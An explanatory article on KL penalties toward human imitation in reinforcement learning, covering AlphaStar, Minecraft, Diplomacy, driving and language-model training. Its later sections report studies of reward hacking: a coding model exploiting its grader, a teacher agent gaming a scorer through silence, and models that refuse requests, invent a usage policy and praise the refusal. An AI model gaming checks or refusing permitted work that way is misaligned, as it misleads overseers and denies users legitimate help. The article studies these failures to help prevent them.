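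The explanation is plausible. Replays contain only selections that a person managed to make, so the supervised policy should give unusual selections a low probability, and the KL penalty then discourages the agent from making them more often. But the only evidence offered for the claim is a statement by Dario Wünsch, the professional player on the team. He found AlphaStar's control excellent and precise, though not superhuman. He also said that when he did several things at once, it sometimes missed some of them, which he attributed to the camera. He mentions neither the replays nor the two extra abilities. The AlphaStar paper does not compare how often agents trained with and without the penalty make unusual selections, which would test the claim directly.

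### Why AlphaStar still needed a speed limit

DeepMind did not rely on imitation alone to keep the agent's speed human, which is why it also capped the agent's actions.

The January 2019 agent, which had looser limits, acted more slowly on average than the two professionals it played. But five days after the announcement, DeepMind clarified that the agent's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than both players'. A short burst can decide a battle, so a human-like average does little to prevent superhuman control.

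The final AlphaStar agents, which had the stricter cap, acted slightly faster than people on average but had lower peaks. They averaged 183 to 211 effective actions per minute, depending on race, compared with 165 to 205 for people. At the 99.9th percentile, which captures the fastest bursts, the agents reached 487 to 655 and people 671 to 1,259.

The agent that DeepMind trained without a cap on its action rate still had the KL penalty. If the researchers are right that it spent its training on fine control of units, the penalty did not stop it from acting faster than people can.

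### Copied habits and new strategies

The way the January agent divided its attention is the clearest candidate for a habit copied from humans. It had no camera to move, but it switched between parts of the map about 30 times per minute, much like the two professionals. DeepMind interpreted this as an implicit focus of attention. The agent may have learned to do this from replays of people, who have to keep moving the camera. But any player with bases and armies in several places must switch between them, and DeepMind had no strong agent trained without replays for comparison.

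Imitation could also pass on the habit of redundant clicking. Many players repeat commands that have no further effect, and a policy trained to predict their actions may learn to do the same. Neither of DeepMind's accounts reports how often AlphaStar repeated commands, so there is no measurement of how much of this habit it copied or whether reinforcement learning removed it.

The professional player Grzegorz Komincz said the agent had "a very human style of gameplay", which he hadn't expected. But Wünsch, also a professional, said it used strategies he had not thought of before.

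AlphaStar's strategies changed during training. Early in the January league, agents favoured risky attacks such as cannon rushes and quick attacks with Dark Templars, invisible Protoss soldiers. Later agents dropped these attacks. Some built more workers than a base normally supports, and others sacrificed two Oracles, a type of aircraft, to disrupt the opponent's economy. The mix of units also changed. DeepMind compared these changes to the way human players have replaced one favoured strategy with another since the game's release.

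Strategy may have changed more than small habits did because building a better army wins enough extra matches to outweigh the KL penalty, while selecting units slightly more efficiently does not.

### Minecraft: keeping skills before they pay off

An experiment in Minecraft shows more clearly what the penalty preserves, because researchers removed it and tracked which skills the agent still learned. In Minecraft, players gather materials in a world of blocks and craft them into tools. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained an agent at OpenAI to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, which usually takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions. The agent used a mouse and keyboard like a person, and it needed 60 attack actions in a row to collect even one log from a tree directly in front of it. A random policy that attacked half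 the time would succeed about once in 10<sup>18</sup> attempts.

Online videos show what happened in a game but not which keys the player pressed. The researchers therefore paid people to play while software recorded their actions, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network to infer actions from video. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the network can also use later frames. The network then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video with actions, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate the labelled play.

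The imitation policy was much weaker than the paid players. In an hour it made 0.19 crafting tables on average, compared with their 5.44, and it never made tools. The researchers fine-tuned it on videos of the early game and then used reinforcement learning, rewarding each item on the way to the pickaxe. Citing AlphaStar, they added a KL penalty toward the frozen policy from before reinforcement learning.

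| Policy at the start of reinforcement learning | KL penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | No | Almost no reward; never collected logs reliably |
| Imitation of all videos | Yes | Reward of about 13; mined iron ore and made furnaces |
| Imitation, then early-game videos | No | Progress stopped after 100,000 episodes, with only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |
| Imitation, then early-game videos | Yes | Reward of about 25; made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |

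The last two rows differ only in the penalty. Baker and colleagues attribute the difference in results to forgetting. At first the agent earns its reward from logs and planks, which does not reinforce what it has learned about pickaxes or furnaces. Without the penalty, it loses those skills before they become useful. AlphaStar could likewise lose what it has learned about aircraft, which are worth little until the agent can handle them.

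The agent with the penalty surpassed people at some tasks. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 57% and 15% for human players with the same goal. People made the diamond pickaxe more often, in 12% of episodes. As in AlphaStar, a penalty toward a weak imitator did not keep the agent at the imitator's level.

The agent in the second row of the table had the penalty but never learned to smelt iron, probably because its imitation policy was too unlikely to do so even with the right materials. The penalty can preserve a skill only if imitation has already made the agent likely enough to perform it by chance.

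### Why partners are different from opponents

In Minecraft the agent had no other player to deal with. In StarCraft II it has one, but only as an opponent. A match between two players is a *zero-sum* game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Such a game has an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. If $p^*$ is a player's equilibrium strategy and $v$ is that player's average reward at equilibrium, then for every strategy $q$ of the opponent,

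$$u(p^*,q)\ge v.$$

At equilibrium the opponent is using a best reply to $p^*$. No other reply earns the opponent more, and whatever the opponent fails to gain goes to the player. In a balanced game $v$ is 0, so the player can expect at least to break even against anyone. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, choosing each option a third of the time breaks even against every opponent, even one who always plays rock, so a safe strategy may miss easy wins.

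In games without cooperation, an agent can in principle find a safe strategy by playing only against itself. In games that involve cooperation, however, self-play can fail with human partners even with unlimited computing power, as Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Their clearest example is language, since agents that invent a way to communicate with each other would almost certainly not invent English.

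Two cars meeting on a narrow road show the difference. Each driver steers left or right, and both receive a reward of 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they don't. Self-play can settle on either side, because both give the maximum reward. If 95% of people steer right, an agent that has learned to steer left will pass them safely only 5% of the time. More self-play won't help, since the agent already gets the maximum reward with copies of itself.

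A small amount of human data can solve this problem. Under a learner-weighted KL penalty, always steering right incurs a penalty of $\ln(1/0.95)\approx0.05$ nats, while always steering left incurs $\ln(1/0.05)\approx3.00$. The rewards are the same, so even a weak penalty favours the human side if it is applied while the agents are still undecided. Once both agents always steer left, one that switches alone loses a reward of 1 and reduces its penalty by about 2.94 nats. Switching alone then benefits the agent only if the penalty's weight is above about 0.34, so replacing a convention takes a stronger penalty than establishing one.

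Human data helped AlphaStar explore and practise against strategies that people use. AlphaStar did not need to learn a partner's conventions, and Bakhtin and colleagues likewise distinguish its KL penalty from attempts to predict people or coordinate with them.

### Diplomacy: learning with and without human conventions

Diplomacy lets researchers test both situations with nearly the same rules. Seven players move armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18 of its 34 supply centres. All players give their orders at the same time. One player's unit can support another's, but only if the support matches the other unit's order. Players thus have to cooperate for a while even though only one can win. In the *no-press* version they cannot talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from moves.

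#### Self-play from scratch

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without human games. On each turn, DORA considers a set of candidate moves for every player and calculates an approximate equilibrium among them. Its networks then learn to predict the equilibrium moves and their value. Because random changes to a whole set of orders rarely help, DORA looks for new candidates by changing the orders of a few neighbouring units.

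In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA beat top human players. It averaged 87% of the available score over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck. The zero-sum argument gives reason to hope for such a result, but DORA had not reached an exact equilibrium and still had serious weaknesses. When the researchers trained another agent specifically to beat it, that agent won 90.5% of the time.

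The results were different in the seven-player game, where a player's score depends on its share of the supply centres and seven equal players average one seventh, or 14.3%. A single DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human games, scored 11.0%, while a single SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%. DORA evidently played well with its own copies, but its conventions were not compatible with SearchBot's.

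The conventions also varied between training runs, so agents trained by the same method could not work together. The researchers trained DORA a second time from a different random start, then placed one copy from each run in games with six copies from the other. The lone agents scored 7.5% and 3.2%.

#### Search with a human anchor

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) extends this kind of search by penalising departures from human play. Its agent takes up to 30 likely moves for each player from an imitation policy and looks for an equilibrium among them, where every player maximises expected score minus a KL penalty for departing from that policy. AlphaStar uses its penalty only in training, whereas this agent applies one each time it chooses a move.

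With a penalty weight of 0.1, the agent predicted human moves as accurately as imitation alone and scored 1.4 times as much. A milder penalty, with a weight of 0.001, made the agent both stronger and more human-like than search without a penalty. It scored about 5% more, and its predictions were about 6% more accurate. DORA chose the same order as a person only 29.1% of the time.

In chess and Go, search guided by a human imitation policy predicted people's moves better than the policy alone. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for strong amateur chess players and from 57.8% to 58.5% for Go professionals, probably because good players look ahead, which a network trained only to imitate does poorly. Keeping an agent as close as possible to an imitation policy therefore does not always make it play as much like a person as possible.

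The Diplomacy search used the learner-weighted form of the KL penalty, while the standard search for chess and Go corresponds to the human-weighted form. Jacob and colleagues found that the choice of form mattered less than having some reasonable penalty. The two forms differ most on actions that people almost never take, and their search rarely considers such actions because it works from a short list of moves that people might make.

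#### Diplodocus against people

The 2022 project by Bakhtin and colleagues combined penalised search with self-play to train two versions of an agent called Diplodocus. The agent uses a range of penalty weights, rather than one, to represent different kinds of players. The higher the weight, the more closely a player follows the imitation policy rather than playing for the best result. During a game, Diplodocus models the players with weights from 0.0001 to 0.1 but chooses its own moves with the lowest. It uses the imitation policy mainly to predict the other players and only lightly to restrict itself. On the first turn, however, it applies a stronger penalty to itself so that its openings are varied and resemble human ones.

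The researchers tested their agents among a mixed group of programs and then in a tournament with 62 people. Each tournament game had one agent and six people, who knew an agent was playing but not which player it was.

| Agent | Use of human data | Score among programs | Score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty toward human policy | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty toward human policy | 28% | 27% |
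| BRBot | Trained to do well against copies of the human policy | 18% | 23% |
| DNVI | Human starting point, no penalty | 15% | Not tested |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |

Each tournament score comes from 50 games and has a standard error of three or four percentage points. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between Diplodocus and BRBot is small enough to be due to chance. By Elo rating, the two Diplodocus agents finished first and third among the 43 participants who had played at least five games, and DORA finished 32nd. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each named one of the Diplodocus agents as the player they would most like to cooperate with.

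DNVI is a useful comparison for AlphaStar because it started from networks trained on human games but had no penalty for departing from human play. It scored only two points more than DORA among the programs. The agents in the table also differed in how they searched during play, but DORA and DNVI still did far worse than Diplodocus-High when all the agents used the same search. Both drifted away from human moves during training, while Diplodocus-High improved its score and continued to predict human moves well. Starting from human-trained parameters did little to keep DNVI compatible with people once self-play began to change those parameters.

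### Driving: thirty minutes of human data

Driving also combines private goals with shared conventions. A car has to reach its destination, but it also has to give way when other drivers expect it to. Researchers have tried to teach such conventions through the reward as well as through human data. GIGAFLOW, a large self-play system from 2025, used no human driving data, and its designers wrote the conventions into the reward instead. According to *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), it needed nine separately tuned reward terms and random variation in the simulated conditions to produce natural, cautious driving.

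*Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) took the other approach. Simulation was slow in early work of this kind, and 140 million steps of self-play over 200 traffic scenes took five days. The 2026 study used 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, and training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. This speed allowed Cornelisse and colleagues to vary the amount of human data and measure the effect.

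An imitation policy first learned from recordings of human driving and was then frozen. A new policy learned by self-play, starting from random parameters rather than from the imitation policy's parameters as in AlphaStar. It received a reward of +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and a human-weighted KL penalty kept it near the frozen policy. Because of the random start, human driving actions could influence the new policy only through this penalty.

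For the test, the policy drove one car through 10,000 new scenes in which all other road users followed their recorded paths.

| Human driving data | Reached destination safely | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no penalty | 96.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 94.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 96.8% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 97.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 97.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

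Thirty minutes of human data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. SMART, an imitation-based system trained on the full 52-day dataset, caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. In one example, the policy without human data squeezed through a narrow gap, while the policy with the penalty waited for the other cars to pass.

The overall success rate barely changed, however, because the policy trained with 30 minutes of data left the road more than twice as often as the one trained without any. Ten minutes of data was too little. The policy trained with that amount caused fewer collisions, but its total collision rate, including those it did not cause, rose from 2.7% to 3.9%, and it completed fewer drives safely. An imitation policy trained on so few examples is probably a poor guide in many of the situations a car encounters.

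Just half an hour of human driving data helped, whereas AlphaStar's supervised policy learned from 971,000 games. AlphaStar needed its replays to learn how to play at all, but exploration is much easier in driving. Each scene lasts nine seconds, and self-play without a penalty already completes nearly all of them. The human data mainly have to favour one way of driving over others that earn the same reward, as in the narrow-road example.

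The experiment also used human information beyond the 30 minutes. Every version, even the one without a penalty, trained in scenes whose maps, starting positions and destinations came from recorded traffic. Someone applying the method in a new city would need that information too, although it is cheaper to collect than full recordings of how people drive.

The test favours human-like timing because the recorded cars cannot react. If the policy pulls out in front of one, that car keeps going, even where a real driver would have braked. A real driver might also be confused by a car that hesitates too long, which a recording cannot show. The Diplomacy tournament was a more demanding test of compatibility because its human players could respond to the agent's actions.

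## What a KL penalty does and does not guarantee

The experiments in Minecraft, Diplomacy and driving show that a KL penalty can help an agent, but they do not show what behavior it rules out. The definition of KL divergence lets us calculate how often an agent could do something that people almost never do while staying within a given divergence of human play. The answer depends on the divergence over a whole game, which can be large even when the divergence at each decision is tiny.

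### From divergence to probability

The probability of a complete game is the product of the player's action probabilities and the probabilities of everything the game and the opponent do in response. Those responses follow the same rules whether the learner or a human is playing, so they cancel when the two probabilities are divided. The logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum, which gives

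$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{game}}(\text{learner}\,\|\,\text{human})=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_{\text{learner}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\bigr)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over games that the learner plays. A divergence of 0.01 nats at one decision is hard to notice. For example, it is the difference between attacking 26% of the time and attacking 20% of the time. Over 3,000 decisions, or about 18 minutes at AlphaStar's average pace, it adds up to 30 nats.

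Now take any event that may happen in a game, and suppose it happens with probability $q$ when people play and $p$ when the learner plays. Sorting games into those with the event and those without it discards information, so it can't increase the divergence. If the total divergence is $K$, then

$$K\ \ge\ p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The terms $p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ are never below $-\ln 2$, and $-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$ is never negative. Therefore $K\ge p\ln(1/q)-\ln 2$, or

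$$p\ \le\ \frac{K+\ln 2}{\ln(1/q)}.$$

If people do something in one game out of a million, $\ln(1/q)$ is about 13.8. With $K=2$, the learner does it in at most 20% of games. (Solving the first inequality exactly gives 18%.) With $K=30$, the formula gives 2.2, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. The limit disappears at 13.8 nats, the smallest KL divergence that lets the learner do it in every game.

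Even the 2-nat limit is loose, because it allows a rate of 18%, which is 180,000 times the human rate. Staying within that limit over 3,000 decisions would require an average divergence of less than 0.0007 nats per decision.

These are worst cases. A learner's 30 nats of divergence may come entirely from thousands of harmless differences in timing and placement, without any behavior that would alarm a human player. But we can't tell from the total divergence where the differences are.

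### Why a penalty is weaker than a hard bound

The calculation assumes that $K$ has a known limit. A hard constraint provides one, but a penalty only puts a price on divergence. Suppose an agent maximises its average reward $V$ minus $\alpha K$. It could always copy the human policy, for a reward of $V_{\text{human}}$ and no penalty, so the best policy must satisfy

$$K\ \le\ \frac{V-V_{\text{human}}}{\alpha}.$$

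AlphaStar's reward for a match lies between −1 and +1, so with this reward alone the divergence $K$ could be at most $2/\alpha$. A weight $\alpha$ of 1 would keep the divergence within 2 nats, but a weight of 0.05 would allow up to 40 nats, which is too loose to limit how likely a one-in-a-million event could become. If the reward has no upper limit, a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty for any finite divergence.

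Cohen, Bengio and colleagues report this problem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024). Once their agent found a high-reward strategy, a fixed penalty had little effect. When they raised the penalty enough to stop the strategy, the agent never learned anything. They instead designed the network so that its total divergence could not exceed a set budget. The cap on AlphaStar's actions was also a hard limit.

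The guarantee also depends on the direction of the divergence. A human-weighted divergence of 2 nats would allow the learner to do something people do in one game in a million in up to $1-e^{-2}\approx 86\%$ of its games, compared with 18% for the learner-weighted one. The human-weighted divergence instead keeps the learner from dropping what people do. If people always do something, the learner must still do it in at least 14% of games.

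### The reference is only a model of people

A training program measures an agent's divergence from a network that imitates people, because it can't measure the divergence from people themselves. An agent can be close to the network without being close to people. Suppose people never take a certain action, the network gives it a probability of 0.001, and the agent matches the network exactly. The agent's divergence from the network is zero, but its divergence from people, weighted by the agent's own action probabilities, is infinite. Imitation training does little to correct the network's error, because removing the extra probability lowers the loss of $-\ln q(a)$ on recorded actions by only about 0.001 nats.

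Cohen and colleagues argue that this gap is widest in unfamiliar situations. Their theorem is about an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the human behaviour it has seen. Each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight, so the imitator favours simple explanations.

A program could behave like a person until some event happens for the first time, and then do whatever earns the most reward. Before the event, it makes the same predictions as the program for ordinary human behaviour, so no recording from that period is evidence against it, and the imitator has to keep giving it some weight. If the extra instructions took 20 bits, that weight would be about a millionth of the ordinary program's. A learner could then follow the reward-maximising plan with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most $20\ln 2\approx 13.9$ nats, however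 long the plan lasted. Real instructions might take many more bits, but the number doesn't depend on how cautious the people in the data were.

More data helps only very slowly. It makes many events familiar, but simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

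#### A test with a silent teacher

No computer can run the ideal imitator, so the researchers tested the idea on Mixtral, a language model that predicts text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and also served as the frozen reference for the teacher. A separate program scored the student's replies from 0 to 1 for positivity, and the agent received more reward for higher scores.

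With a KL budget of 20 nats per conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies received a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the agent's first few silences. After those, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing it added almost no divergence. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent learned the same behavior with moderate success.

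If a policy always does something and its KL divergence from the reference is 10 nats, the reference must give that behavior a probability of at least $e^{-10}$, or about one in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence. In GPT-3.5's comparisons of transcripts, the untrained Mixtral teacher beat the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

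The experiment supports the claim that a learner can exploit an imitator's uncertainty about simple behaviour. It doesn't test the theorem's further claim that policies with nearly the highest possible reward are simple to describe, because silence is simple for other reasons. The researchers acknowledge that systems at the time were too weak to show the full failure.

#### Possible remedies

Cohen and colleagues propose a *pessimistic* imitator. It considers several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a human for help. If the correct model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Limiting divergence from the imitator then also limits divergence from the person. Nobody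 knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, so the proposal has no experimental results.

A simpler approach is to reduce the penalty where the reference model is uncertain. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weights each term by that model's certainty and reports better results than with the standard penalty on addition problems. This gives the agent more room to explore, which is the opposite of the pessimistic imitator's aim. It also doesn't help when the reference model is confidently wrong, as AlphaStar's supervised policy might be in a position no person has reached.

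### Human behaviour includes bad behaviour

Even a perfect model of human play would reproduce human mistakes. If people make a certain blunder in 5% of games, a learner with zero divergence from them also makes it in 5%. With a learner-weighted divergence of 2 nats, the learner could make it in up to 82% of games, so the penalty offers little protection against a blunder that is already common.

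The usual remedies for bad habits in the human replays are to choose better examples and to let the reward correct what remains, as AlphaStar's designers did. But training on a reward corrects only faults that lower the reward. If a bad habit raises the reward, the agent learns to do it more, and the KL penalty does little to discourage it because human players do it too.

### Errors in the reward

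*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the measured reward as the sum of the real benefit and an error, and shows that the result of a small divergence depends on how often very large errors occur. The error is *heavy-tailed* if very large values are rare but much more common than under, say, a normal distribution.

In an invented example, some worthless answers get a score of $t$ by mistake, while ordinary answers score about 0. A learner that gives such a worthless answer with probability $10/t$ gains 10 points on average. The original policy gives one with probability $1/t^2$ in the heavy-tailed case and $e^{-t}$ in the light-tailed case.

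| Mistaken score $t$ | How often the learner gets it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 nats | 10.0 nats |

With heavy tails, the learner can keep the same gain in measured reward while its divergence shrinks towards zero. It does this by behaving like the original policy in 9,999 games out of 10,000 and getting an extremely high score in the other one. The penalty for this is tiny, and the extra score benefits nobody. With light tails, the same gain always requires a divergence of about 10 nats.

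The researchers also prove that weakening the penalty can raise the real benefit without bound if the error is light-tailed and unrelated to that benefit, and neither the benefit nor the measured reward has abrupt limits. They think the error and the benefit are probably related in practice, so this result isn't a guarantee for real systems.

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, networks that score text, and found that the score distributions looked mostly light-tailed. For one model, a search for high-scoring text found a sequence that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. Producing that sequence 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13 nats. Both models were fairly small, and Kwa and colleagues warn that future rewards could have heavier tails. A bounded reward prevents rare, extreme scores from dominating the average.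 AlphaStar's match reward never exceeded +1, so no single result could make up for thousands of ordinary games.

### The penalty in language models

Language models became the main setting in which researchers trained agents on an estimated reward. In the year of AlphaStar, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI described the method in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They asked people to choose the best of four texts and trained a reward model to predict the choices. They then used reinforcement learning to make the language model write text that scored well, with the reward

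$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the given text, $y$ is the continuation, $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the learner and $\rho$ is the original model. The last term, averaged over the learner's texts, is $\beta$ times the learner-weighted KL divergence.

Unlike AlphaStar's penalty, this one was meant to keep the learner near the kind of text for which the reward model's scores were reliable. It also encouraged variety. People judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent. Evaluators preferred the positive continuations of the model trained with 5,000 human comparisons to the original model's 88% of the time.

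Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same penalty weight could end at very different divergences, so in some experiments they set a target divergence and adjusted the weight during training, by up to 2% at a time. This makes the penalty behave more like a limit, though the divergence can still exceed the target before the weight has adjusted enough.

#### Over-optimisation

A reward model's score can keep rising after the text has stopped improving. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of texts labelled by the gold model. They then trained language models to score well on the smaller models and used the gold model to score the results.

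The gold score first rose and then fell as the learner moved away from its starting policy. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the curve was close to

$$R_{\text{gold}}=d\,(a-b\ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. For illustration, $a=1$ and $b=0.4$ put the peak at 20 nats, with a gold score of 1.79. By 100 nats the score has dropped to 0.79. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores.

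Adding a KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. They also found that picking the best of many samples uses far less divergence than reinforcement learning does. The same divergence therefore doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

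*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the same curve to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the gold-model design with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). Their law relates performance to both the divergence budget and the amount of preference data, and explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

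#### Whether to keep it

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still described the KL penalty as typical of training on human preferences. By then, many recipes for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, had dropped it. *LSPO* (2025) explains that one of these, DAPO, removes the KL term and relies on limits on each update.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues give two reasons for dropping the KL penalty: it slows training and may not improve the result. They warn that dropping it is riskier when a learned model provides the reward, because the agent may exploit a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task (*reward hacking*). Their alternative favours policies whose reward changes little when the network's parameters change slightly, on the theory that a sharp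 peak in the reward is often a mistake. It did better than a KL penalty in their experiments, but they don't rule out training settling on a broad region where the reward is wrong.

A KL penalty strong enough to suppress reward hacking can also block useful learning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained on coding tasks learned to exploit the program that graded it, and did so in up to 49.8% of cases. A stronger KL penalty suppressed this, but accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's. Another regulariser that the paper proposes cut hacking to almost zero and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

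*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a case in which training without a penalty made hacks rarer. Raising the penalty weight to 0.3 cancelled that improvement, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%, because the penalty pulled the model back to its original mixture of honest solutions and hacks. As with AlphaStar's human blunders, the reference helps only if its behavior is better than what training would produce without the penalty.

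In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues found no benefit from the KL penalty when they trained models on scores from other language models, and they left it out of their main experiments. Some of their models learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and then praise the refusal. The gold judge gave these answers high scores, so a gold model is an imperfect substitute for people. This also limits what the earlier measurements of over-optimisation can show.

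The penalty's effect also depends on how programmers implement it. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues compared common versions in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025). Adding up the divergence over all possible texts is impossible, so programs estimate it from the tokens that the learner has produced. If $r$ is the reference's probability for a token divided by the learner's, two common estimates are $-\ln r$ and $r-1-\ln r$. Both have the right average, but they can push the policy in different directions:

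| Estimate | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $-\ln r$ | Correct learner-weighted penalty; stable | No penalty on average; unstable |
| $r-1-\ln r$ | Wrong direction of change; collapsed | Human-weighted penalty on each token; stable |

The last version is common in GRPO, a popular algorithm for training language models. Engineers who use it may think they have a learner-weighted penalty, which limits rare actions more strongly, when they have the human-weighted one. On mathematics problems, the correct version gave better results than the GRPO version.

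With either stable version of the penalty, a larger weight lowered performance when the training data came from the current policy. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that performance did not simply rise or fall with the weight. Shah and colleagues also trained on data from older versions of the policy, a more extreme form of the delay in AlphaStar's own system. In those tests, both stable versions of the penalty prevented failures that occurred without one. So a penalty can be worth keeping for stability even when the reward is exact.

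#### Divergence and forgetting

AlphaStar's designers also wanted the penalty to preserve what the agent had learned from people. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated tasks to see how much it had forgotten. Reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than imitating fixed examples, even without a KL penalty.

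The researchers attribute this to the source of the training data. Reinforcement learning makes some of the model's own answers more probable, so it tends to find a good policy near the one it started with. Fixed examples can pull the model towards answers it would rarely have given. In a small image-recognition experiment, divergence from the original policy, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. When the researchers chose fixed examples that kept this divergence as small as possible, imitation caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

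For language models, the figure was 71%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites only the 96%, which makes the relationship look stronger than it is. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting.

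These results help explain why some language-model recipes work without the penalty, but they don't show that AlphaStar could have worked without it. Like the Minecraft agent, AlphaStar had to keep some skills for a long time before they led to reward, and its opponents kept changing.

### From an exact reward to an estimated one

DeepMind wanted AlphaStar to win, and the main reward measured exactly that, using the result reported by the game engine. If an agent moved far from human play and won more matches, it had really improved against those opponents. The KL penalty was needed only to help the agent learn, so it could be weak enough for the reward to outweigh it.

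The same weakness is dangerous when the reward is estimated, because the reward can outweigh the penalty when the agent finds a flaw in the scoring, just as it can when the agent finds a better strategy. AlphaStar's success is therefore evidence that a KL penalty can preserve useful behaviour during long training, but not that it can protect against a mistaken reward.

Even in StarCraft II, some rewards only approximated what the designers wanted. For example, agents could collect the build-order reward while skipping the critical units.

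Language models trained on answers that can be checked are closer to AlphaStar's situation. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues note in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) that rewards from such checks support much longer training than reward models based on preferences. But a check is exact only if passing it requires doing the task, as the coding model that exploited its grader showed.

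Where no such check exists, researchers can keep correcting the reward as the agent changes. Ziegler and colleagues collected new human comparisons during training. On one summarising task, people preferred the resulting model 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's texts. Baldo and colleagues have a language model periodically inspect the learner's answers and write new penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward. AlphaStar's match reward needed no such corrections, because the game engine identified the winner correctly however strange the play became.
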